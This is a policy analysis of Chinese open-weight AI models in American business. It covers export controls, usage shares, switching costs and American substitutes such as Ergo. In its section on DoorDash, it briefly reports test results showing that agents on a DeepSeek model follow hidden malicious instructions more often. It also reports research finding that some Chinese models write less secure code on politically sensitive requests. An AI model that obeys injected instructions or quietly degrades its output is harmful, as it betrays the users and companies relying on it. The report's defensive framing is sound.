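Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and there is no sign that Beijing had published a final version by early December. On 17 November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* still called it a draft. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a note that the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, also calls the changes proposed, although the firm may have written it earlier. The ministry has kept adding other controls. On 30 November it announced that exporting some legged robots and their software would require a licence from 29 December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*.

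### How Beijing could shrink the supply of models

Beijing could reduce the supply of Chinese open-weight models even if Washington did nothing, most directly by refusing or delaying licences for models that foreign hosts want to run. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Colville adds that it is still unclear what the ministry's promise of immediate clearance means in practice.

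Developers may also hold back before anyone orders them to. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of tools for attacking critical systems, which gives all three companies a reason for caution. But Alibaba had already tried keeping its best model closed for commercial reasons. The companies also had other reasons to worry about misuse, since the security firm CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but it is unclear how much.

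The size threshold will cover more models over time. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion weights by late October, but Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion. If the threshold stays the same, most of the strongest Chinese models could soon need a licence.

Some incentives work in the other direction, at least for now. Because the draft exempts technology that is already public, ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to release models that would exceed the thresholds before the rule becomes final. Later, developers could stay just below 2 trillion weights, since they choose how large to make a model. If the ministry grants automatic licences as freely as it has promised, open releases would continue much as before.

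If Beijing did become strict, Chinese developers would lose foreign hosts everywhere, while an American ban would remove only the hosts that American law can reach. The revenue-sharing contracts for future Kimi models could disappear without any American law, and a ban on American hosts would then add little. If Washington banned hosting first, Beijing's automatic licences would make it easy for Chinese developers to move foreign customers to Chinese-owned clouds. Those customers would still pay for Chinese models, and Chinese companies would also collect the money American hosts had been earning.

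## What companies that use Chinese models would lose

Restricting Chinese models could be expensive for the American companies that use them, even if it barely slowed Chinese developers. The total cost depends on how many companies use the models and how hard it would be for each to switch. Nobody has a full count of these companies, because much of the use leaves no sales record.

### How much American business uses Chinese models

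Most published figures come from OpenRouter, the marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts. They range from 30% to about two thirds, largely because they are shares of different totals:

- Between 30% and 46% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter each week from 8 February to early July 2026 went to Chinese models. CNBC published the figure, and Global Times' *US firms' growing adoption highlights rising competitiveness of Chinese AI models* repeats it.
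- In August, 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models from any country. The House committees use this figure, and Uren adds that most of it was Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore somewhere between 30% and 60%.
- About 61% of tokens worldwide went to Chinese models in mid-2026, according to The National Law Review. That number may cover only the ten most-used models, but JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of OpenRouter's public data, gives nearly two thirds of all use for July.
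- In the week to 22 November, at least 53% of tokens worldwide went to Chinese models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counts 111 trillion tokens for the six Chinese models in the top nine, out of 210 trillion for the whole platform. As a share of the top nine alone, the same 111 trillion would be 85%.

Only the CNBC and House figures cover American users. They suggest that Chinese models now receive between a third and a half of American traffic on OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Global Times also reports an 11% average for "the past 12 months", but The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives 11% as last year's average. The Decoder must be right, because five months above 30% would alone raise a 12-month average above 12%.

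OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are not typical of American companies. The venture investor Tunguz observes in *Competition is a discovery procedure* that users test each new model on a large scale, and its token use then surges. OpenRouter's data also leave out traffic that goes straight to a model maker's own API, which is how most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy. JDN found that OpenAI did not rank first on the platform in any month of the past year, probably for this reason.

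A share measured on OpenRouter could differ greatly from the national share. If, for illustration, OpenRouter carried a tenth of American companies' tokens and the rest all went to closed American models, a 46% share on OpenRouter would be less than 5% of the national total. AI Central's *The Undercut* presented the same 46%, from the platform's highest week, as nearly half of all American business use of AI.

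Token counts also overstate how much customers spend on Chinese models. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, according to The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Customers seem to send Chinese models their bulk work and pay American developers for the harder jobs.

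But OpenRouter also misses a lot of the use of Chinese models. It doesn't count models that companies run on their own machines or rent from Amazon or another cloud, or modified copies with new names. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the main site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Many of those downloads were outside the United States, and a download may never lead to use.

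OpenRouter's figures therefore can't give even a rough national share, but they show that Chinese models are a normal choice among American developers who compare models. The best evidence for larger companies is what three of them told Congress.

### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They added DoorDash in July. All three companies gave the committees documents and briefed their staff. They said they choose models for performance, cost, flexibility and latency (the delay before a model answers), and that Chinese open-weight models compete well on all four. The chairmen had conceded much of this in their letter to DoorDash, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use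 of Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees accept that Airbnb's use of American hosting providers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba and has paid it nothing.

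Anysphere depends more heavily on Chinese work. It made Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool it sells, Cursor, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Running the model in the United States would not settle every concern about a coding tool. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cite research finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive subjects.

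DoorDash gave the committees the most detail. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. DoorDash defined that as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family, for a total of at least $125,000. The total could be far higher, but the number of families alone doesn't show that DoorDash relies heavily on Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, one of its co-founders has said the company sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi.

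DoorDash also said that it treats everything that goes into or comes out of a model as untrusted, including any action the model proposes. It checks model files against their cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, support this caution. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. These results apply only to the model versions tested.

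Uren says the House report is vague about specific dangers, and argues that organisations should plan for hidden flaws in any AI system, wherever it was made. If he is right, a company that switched to an American model would still need most of DoorDash's precautions and would save little by dropping the rest.

### Price, modification, privacy and control

The most obvious loss is the low price. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter estimates that Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper than American ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the low prices to the public weights. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts undercut one another until prices approach the cost of computing. The developer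 of a closed model has no rivals selling the same model.

Companies would also lose flexibility, the subject of Airbnb's complaint. A company with the weights can train the model on its own records, change the model's behaviour however it likes and keep the result. Some closed developers also let customers tune a model, but the customer can't move the tuned model off the developer's servers. Two companies that pay the same price per token could therefore lose very different amounts, depending on how much they customise their models.

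A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its records out of other people's hands. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with names removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to show that a cloud provider or a court controls what happens to the records. It also cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who argues that customers of closed models give up business knowledge through their requests, on top of the money they pay. A court could still order a company to hand over records from its own machines, but the company would know about the order and could contest it.

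This privacy is no longer limited to large companies. Laptops that can run models of about 120 billion weights were due to go on sale in autumn 2026. Li Jianian, a Los Angeles entrepreneur, runs GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work, according to The Business Times.

Having the weights also protects a company from losing access to a model. When the Commerce Department's June letter forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could only wait or switch. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. Nobody can cut off a company's downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 this way. Companies that rent an open-weight model are also protected, though less fully, because they can move to another host if the first one drops it.

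Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in July that makes the same case for control. Its signatories, who included Nvidia and Dell, have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips, servers and cloud services that those models run on. Their argument still holds for customers such as Airbnb, but it applies to open weights in general, since a company could also modify, keep and privately run a good American open-weight model.

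### What switching would cost

The following example uses prices from summer 2026. US and Chinese developers have since released newer models, so the method matters more than the exact totals. Figures marked as assumed are only illustrations.

Suppose a company that makes help-desk software uses a fine-tuned GLM-5.2 to draft one million replies a month. Each reply takes 2,000 output tokens, so the company uses 2 billion a month. At $4.40 per million, it pays $8,800. (The example leaves out input tokens, which would raise every bill.)

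Claude Sonnet 5, the cheaper American option, costs $10 per million tokens. Global Times reports that GLM-5.2 came within 1% of the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 on a major benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, which implies a price of about $22 for Opus 4.8. If both American models needed the same 2,000 tokens per reply, the monthly bill for a million replies would rise to $20,000 with Sonnet 5 and $44,000 with Opus 4.8.

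But models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. One may write long reasoning before it answers, which the customer also pays for. Another may fail more often, so the software has to retry. Comparisons should therefore use tokens per finished task, which the table assumes to be 1,800 for Sonnet 5 and 1,500 for Opus 4.8.

Switching also has a one-time cost. The company can't carry its fine-tuned weights over to a closed model, so its engineers have to reproduce the old model's behaviour with new instructions and whatever tuning the developer allows. The table includes $120,000 for this work, assuming two engineers spend three months on it at $20,000 a month each. It includes another $30,000 for testing the new system, part of which pays people to compare old replies with new ones. Spread over a year, the $150,000 comes to $12,500 a month. The company's other running costs, such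 as support staff and engineers, stay at an assumed $60,000 a month.

| Monthly cost | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $10 | about $22 |
| Tokens per finished reply (assumed) | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Token bill | $8,800 | $18,000 | $33,000 |
| Other running costs (assumed) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Retraining and retesting (assumed) | none | $12,500 | $12,500 |
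| Total in the first year | $68,800 | $90,500 | $105,500 |
| Total after the first year | $68,800 | $78,000 | $93,000 |

Opus 4.8 costs five times as much per token, but switching to it raises the company's total costs by about 53% (about $440,000) in the first year and 35% after that. Switching to Sonnet 5 raises them by 32% (about $260,000) in the first year and 13% after that.

Small differences in quality could change these results more than the token prices do. Suppose a person has to rewrite each bad reply, at a cost of $2. If Sonnet 5's rate of bad replies were one percentage point lower than GLM-5.2's, the company would save $20,000 a month on rewriting, more than twice the $9,200 that switching adds to its token bill. If the rate were one point higher, the company would spend an extra $20,000 a month on rewriting, on top of the higher token bill. A company can't know which will happen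 until it has tested both models on its own work.

### Why "up to 30 times" is not the ratio of total costs

The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. AI Central lists a larger gap in mid-2026, when DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, about 36 times as much. But V4 Flash was DeepSeek's small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 was a leading one, so few companies would have chosen between them for the same task. The gap between models of similar ability was closer to the fivefold difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

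Even if Opus 4.8 did cost 30 times as much per token, switching to it would raise a company's total costs by a smaller factor, because the company's other costs would stay the same. The help-desk company would have paid about $1,500 a month for its 2 billion tokens if its first model had cost a thirtieth as much as Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus 4.8 with no change in token use would raise that to $44,000. With the $60,000 of other costs, its total would rise from about $61,500 to $104,000, or 1.7 times as much. If it used ten times as many tokens and had the same other costs, the switch would make its total 6.7 times as much. The total would rise nearly 30-fold only if the company spent nearly all its money on tokens.

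For companies that run the weights themselves, the price per token is a poor guide even to the cost of the model. The House report doesn't estimate the cost of running models on private machines, which a company pays for whether they are busy or idle. Suppose a company rents a server for $20,000 a month that can produce 10 billion tokens in that time. The server costs $2 per million tokens if it is fully used, but $20 per million, nearly the price of Opus 4.8, if the company needs only 1 billion tokens. At that volume, the company would be paying for privacy and control, and giving up its Chinese model might save it money.

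Companies that moved towards Chinese models also report smaller savings than the price ratios suggest. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, runs 1,200 AI agents on Chinese models and halved its AI spending, according to AI Central. Lindy, a start-up that automates office work, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Its chief executive expects to save millions of dollars, but has not said what share of Lindy's costs that is.

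American prices have also fallen. OpenAI announced cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. These cuts make it cheaper to switch to American models now, but The Business Times credits Chinese competition for them, so a ban could remove part of the reason for keeping prices low.

### Who would lose most

Higher prices would most affect start-ups whose main cost is tokens. In the example, Sonnet 5 adds $9,200 a month to the token bill, which would raise total spending by 18% for a company that spends $50,000 a month. For a company with thousands of employees, the increase would be negligible. The Atlantic Council reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote in July to oppose a ban, calling it "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not have to pay. They cited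 a survey in which nearly half of founders said their products used open-weight models. The survey covered founders in Y Combinator's network, and the figure includes open-weight models from every country, so the share that depends on Chinese models is probably smaller.

Companies that have modified Chinese models would face the largest one-off costs. Anysphere would have to choose a new base model and repeat its training, and Airbnb would have to do the same for its customised versions of Qwen. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Thomson Reuters, which retrained Qwen, would probably be in a similar position.

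If Congress or federal agencies adopted the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, a contractor that kept using one might risk a contract worth millions of dollars to save a few thousand dollars a month. Most contractors would immediately stop using Chinese models. Finding out whether their suppliers use them would cost more than dropping the models.

Restrictions would also affect smaller hosting providers. Amazon could sell customers one of its many other models, but a host that attracts customers mainly with the latest Kimi or GLM would have less to offer.

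Many companies would lose little. Those whose staff use ChatGPT or Claude by subscription would not notice a restriction. Others treat models as interchangeable. Harpreet Arora of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, told CNBC that business teams send each task to the cheapest model that is good enough. These teams could replace a Chinese model by changing a setting, checking the results and paying somewhat more. DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

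A company can reduce its exposure before any law passes. TechRepublic recommends keeping a tested replacement plan and an inventory of every model in use, with its source, licence and file hashes. The inventory is useful even without a ban, because a developer may change a model's licence or someone may find a security flaw.

### Would waiting make removal more expensive?

The House chairmen accept that removing Chinese models now would cost something, but argue that removing them later would cost much more. Their main example is the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. Each purchase that carriers made after the first warning added to the equipment that later had to be removed. The chairmen urge the country not to wait five years and then face "another costly rip and replace effort".

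Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that companies will act unless forced to. Smalley reports that he expects them to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Each company saves money today, but the harm from the country's dependence falls partly on others, so private decisions could leave the country using more Chinese models than it would choose.

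However, replacing software is much cheaper than replacing telephone equipment. A carrier had to buy new radios, send crews to each tower and keep the network running in the meantime. A company that uses a model through an API can often switch without new equipment. The DoorDash case suggests that most uses are easy to move to another model and a few are hard.

Replacing one deeply embedded model would cost roughly $360,000 if it took three engineers six months at $20,000 a month each. At that rate, American companies would have to replace nearly 14,000 such systems before the total reached $5 billion. Nobody knows how many there are now. Waiting could become expensive if their number grew as fast as token use on OpenRouter, which JDN found had multiplied almost 18 times in 11 months. But much of that growth comes from developers trying models and existing users sending more text, neither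 of which makes a model harder to replace.

The models could be harder to find than Huawei's radios, which inspectors could see on a tower. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can rename copies of the models without disclosing their origin. Each month that restrictions are delayed adds more renamed copies, so the cost of tracing them would grow even if each one remained cheap to replace.

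Models also go out of date much faster than telephone equipment. Tunguz shows that the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi within about a year, and then to newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. A company that wants to keep up will replace its base model regularly anyway. If it has kept its own training data and tests, it can reuse them on the next model, whichever country that model comes from. If a rule applied only to new versions and gave enough notice, many companies could switch when they were already due to retrain.

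The chairmen have a better case about future prices. They warn that a model that is cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on. DeepSeek significantly raised the API prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Customers can avoid such an increase if the weights are public and another host offers them under a free licence, but not if the developer keeps its next model closed or takes a share of every host's revenue, as Moonshot does with K3. Companies that modify their models and buy each new Chinese version have the most to lose from waiting, because leaving becomes more expensive over time and they have less control over price.

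## Whether other open-weight models could take their place

A company that had to give up Kimi or GLM could switch to an open-weight model made outside China, if a good enough one existed. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China reported that the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers wanted. Eleven days later Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights that anyone can download.

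A substitute has to pass four tests:

- **Capability:** it does the company's own tasks about as well as the Chinese model did.
- **Cost per finished task:** it is still affordable after counting failed attempts and the work of repairing them.
- **Licence:** the company may use, modify and sell it in the ways its business needs.
- **Future versions:** the company can expect newer models on similar terms, since a model falls behind within months.

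### Capability

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. The table gives the main results, all out of 100.

| Model | Amazon's private coding test | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | AutomationBench-AA (professional work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines Lab, US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
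| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |

Amazon built the private test from real tasks in its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept those tasks out of training. Ergo beat every other open-weight model on it and on Amazon's two other private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported. Most gaps were small, but Kimi was far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on a related set of science tasks (35.7 against 21.3). Artificial Analysis also ranks Kimi higher, at 46.6 points to Ergo's 38, according to International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff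 Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026).

The closed model, Opus 5.5, again did better on private tests. Ergo and Kimi both beat it on DeepSWE, but on Amazon's private tasks Ergo trailed it by 20 points and Kimi by 27. However, Amazon made Ergo and may have trained it on similar work. A company that replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would probably lose little on ordinary programming and more on command-line agents or scientific computing. Ergo handles only text, so it could not replace a model that reads images.

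The other candidates are weaker. Inkling 2 Small came closest to Ergo on Amazon's private tasks but did badly at command-line work, where Mistral Large 4 was better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra failed almost every long task. Its successor, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* points out that nobody can check Nvidia's claims for it until then.

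Amazon left out Google's Gemma family of small models and OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released its two models in August 2025, its first open-weight releases in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*. The Gemma and gpt-oss models can do simple jobs on a company's own machines, but they are not replacements for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

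### Cost per finished task

On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026), Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long as Ergo and cost about ten times as much, which works out to roughly 50 minutes and $14 per task.

If these averages include failed attempts, each solved task cost about $2.16 with Ergo, $2.70 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $16.50 with Opus 5.5. An engineer also has to notice each failure and do the work, which adds to the cost. Ergo failed on about 35 tasks in 100 and Opus 5.5 on about 15. Opus 5.5 would therefore be cheaper if each failure cost the company more than about $64, which is half an hour of an engineer's time at the $20,000 a month assumed earlier.

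Ergo therefore saves money mainly where software can check its results automatically. A company with such checks could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus 5.5, at an average cost of about $6.30 per task.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran a small test of a different kind of work, asking both models to turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04. Opus 5.5 supplied 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, followed the requested format more closely and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien judged the difference worth the higher price. This was one run of one task, but it shows that a cheap model that can finish a job isn't always a substitute for a better one.

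Ergo compares well with Chinese models on price. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge, said these are not launch prices. The help-desk company in the earlier example pays $8,800 a month for GLM-5.2's output and would pay $6,000 for the same number of tokens from Ergo. With the same retraining costs as before, its total would be $78,500 a month in the first year, compared with $68,800 for keeping GLM-5.2 and $90,500 for Claude Sonnet 5. After the first year, the total would fall to $66,000 a month, slightly less than the company pays now. This assumes that Ergo writes replies of the same length and quality as GLM-5.2, which the company would have to test.

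A company can also run Ergo itself. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, the smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which a medium-sized company could afford.

### Licences and future versions

Ergo's licence lets companies run, modify and redistribute the model commercially, under an acceptable-use policy. A company that sells model access needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Moonshot set the same threshold for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so a customer moving from Kimi to Ergo would lose few rights. A customer moving from GLM-5.2 would lose more, because its MIT licence has no such condition.

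Competition among hosts keeps GLM-5.2 cheap. The condition also weakens that kind of competition for Ergo, because a large host that wants to sell it has to reach a deal with Amazon, its competitor. Customers' main protection against a later price rise is the right to run Ergo themselves. Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026) reports that in July Thinking Machines Lab chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its first model, Inkling.

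Amazon covers customers of Bedrock, its hosting service, against claims that Ergo's output infringes intellectual property, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Downloading the model doesn't come with this protection.

The main weakness of American supply is uncertainty about future versions. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights voluntarily and as one-off events, so nobody can plan around the next release. Amazon calls Ergo a first step and plans to train larger models, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, but that plan does not commit it to publishing them. Nvidia has made the firmest commitment. It has announced three Nemotron 4 models and calls open models a long-term commitment,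 according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

The supply of Chinese open-weight models is not assured either. Before Beijing drafted its export controls, China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options that included barring public release of their best models, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

### Why American supply has been thin

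The best American models earn more when their weights stay private. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run. If it keeps the weights private and charges $20, it earns $18 per million tokens and recovers its money after about 28 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, competing hosts might push the price down to $3. If the developer served a quarter of the traffic, it would earn 25 cents per million tokens used across all hosts. It would then need total use of 2,000 trillion tokens to recover its money, about 70 times as many, and free weights rarely increase use that much.

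Publishing weights also makes a model easier to copy. The Manhattan Institute says fear of distillation is one reason the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed.

Legal risk may have discouraged some releases of American open-weight models, but the lost revenue explains the shortage better. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an opinion article by Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies, blames Washington and California. It argues that proposed licensing systems and California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers monitor what others did with their models, convinced American companies that publishing weights was legally risky. But the article also says that policy has since become friendlier, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for "a supportive environment for open models", as AI Central's *America's AI Action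 Plan* quotes it. In November 2026 the House committees still found American supply inadequate.

In December 2025 the supply of alternatives looked likely to shrink further. Meta, the maker of Llama, was considering a move to closed models, according to TradingPedia's *Nvidia Expands Open-Source AI Lineup With Next-Generation Nemotron Models* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, but that model is far behind Ergo. In November 2025 the start-up Deep Cogito advertised the "best open-weight LLM by a US company", which it had built on a DeepSeek base, according to The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company"*.

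The companies that can afford to give a model away sell something that people need in order to use it:

| Company | What it sells alongside the free model | Why free weights help |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Every company that runs an open model needs processors |
| Amazon | Cloud services and its own chips | Ergo runs fastest on Amazon's Trainium chips |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker, a service for customising models | Customers pay to adapt the model |

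Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) reports that Nvidia sees less need than Amazon to restrict resale, because it earns money whoever hosts the model. Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion to its own computing capacity over five years and says a growing share will go to training open models.

Amazon's chip business was taking in more than $25 billion a year by mid-2026. A GeekWire report carried by AI Central's *Amazon Endorses Open Weight* describes Amazon's strategy as "give away the model and sell the speed". Ergo also lets Amazon serve an open model without sharing revenue with Moonshot.

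Amazon turned to open weights after its closed Nova models fell behind the frontier, much as Moonshot did after its first closed model failed. Companies that are behind have less revenue from closed models to lose. If Amazon caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have less reason to release open weights, and a company that builds on Ergo has to allow for the possibility that Amazon might stop.

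American open models also depend on Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in the post-training of its Inkling model, and promised that its next model would not rely on other developers' data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Inkling's design also largely follows DeepSeek-V3's. A strict ban could therefore make American substitutes harder to build, and a loose definition of "Chinese" could cover some of them.

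### Proposals to build an American supply

The House committees put "Build the American Alternative" first among their groups of recommendations. They propose a national initiative with four parts:

1. Qualified American developers would get public computing power.
2. They would share facilities for testing their models.
3. They would have lawful access to the leading American models for training.
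4. Federal agencies would buy the results, which would give developers a dependable first customer.

Uren, who supports the idea, adds that the committees suggest a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Neither Uren nor Mint reports a budget or a start date. For scale, a public programme worth 1% of Nvidia's commitment would cost $1 billion over five years.

The third part would be the most useful and the hardest to arrange. It amounts to legal distillation, which would give American open developers the shortcut that officials accuse Moonshot of taking. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to let others copy some of their models' abilities and publish the result for anyone, including Chinese laboratories, to download. Uren expects their lobbyists to fight it. The government could pay them for access, though that would add to the cost.

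Purchasing commitments would address the revenue problem directly, because a developer could borrow or raise money against a signed contract. But a promise to buy hosted access to an open model would mostly pay the host, which may not be the developer. To fund training, agencies would have to pay a developer to build the model, or pay it when it publishes the weights.

A separate public computing bill in Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would write into law the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing power, as its sponsor explained in a hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press. That would help universities study and adapt open models, but the programme is meant for research, and a model that competes with Kimi needs a far larger training run.

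The Manhattan Institute would use a legal privilege instead of public money. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The institute would grant this protection to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a fixed schedule, after independent risk tests. This would address the uncertainty about future versions at little cost to taxpayers. But the institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. A laboratory could also refuse the deal if it decided that the protection was worth less than the revenue from keeping its models closed.

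None of these plans would work quickly. Even Amazon, which has its own chips and data centres, took 11 months to release Ergo after starting the project. Senator Hawley's import ban would give 180 days' notice, which is too short for a developer that began when the bill passed. Customers would have to choose among models that were already finished or nearly finished.

### Would a ban create demand for American open models?

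Supporters of a restriction can argue that it would give American developers a reason to build a replacement, because customers of the Chinese models would need another open model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which opposes a rushed ban, says the spread of Chinese models among American firms is displacing America's open-source developers.

Ergo is some evidence that even the threat of restrictions helps American alternatives. DeSantis said that customers had raised concerns about rules that might block Chinese models or force companies to disclose that they use them, and Amazon presented Ergo partly as the American alternative. But Amazon started the project around January 2026, six months before Kimi K3 revived the push for a ban, and its wish to sell chips is enough to explain the release. The threat has probably done more to help Amazon sell Ergo than to make Amazon build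 it.

The opposing argument is that most customers would move to closed services. OpenRouter's usage figures allow a rough estimate. Chinese models took 46% of American companies' tokens there in their best week before July 2026, and open-weight models from all countries took 60% of American requests in August. Although the figures come from different months, together they imply shares of about 14% for other open models and 40% for closed ones. If customers moved their Chinese-model tokens in proportion to those shares after a ban, about a quarter would go to other open models and the rest to closed ones.

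That estimate is probably too low for open models, since it predates Ergo and assumes that people who chose open weights have no preference for them. Much depends on why companies chose Chinese models. Airbnb wanted to modify its models freely, so it would have a strong reason to pick Ergo or Inkling. A company that only wanted a low price could take any cheap model, open or closed. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that cost is pushing companies away from the largest models. That helps Ergo, but it equally helps the small, cheap models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

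Cursor needs weights it can train further, so if it does phase out Chinese models, its next choice will be an early test of the claim that displaced customers stay with open models. Choosing Ergo would support the claim, while choosing Grok, which belongs to Cursor's owner, would be harder to interpret.

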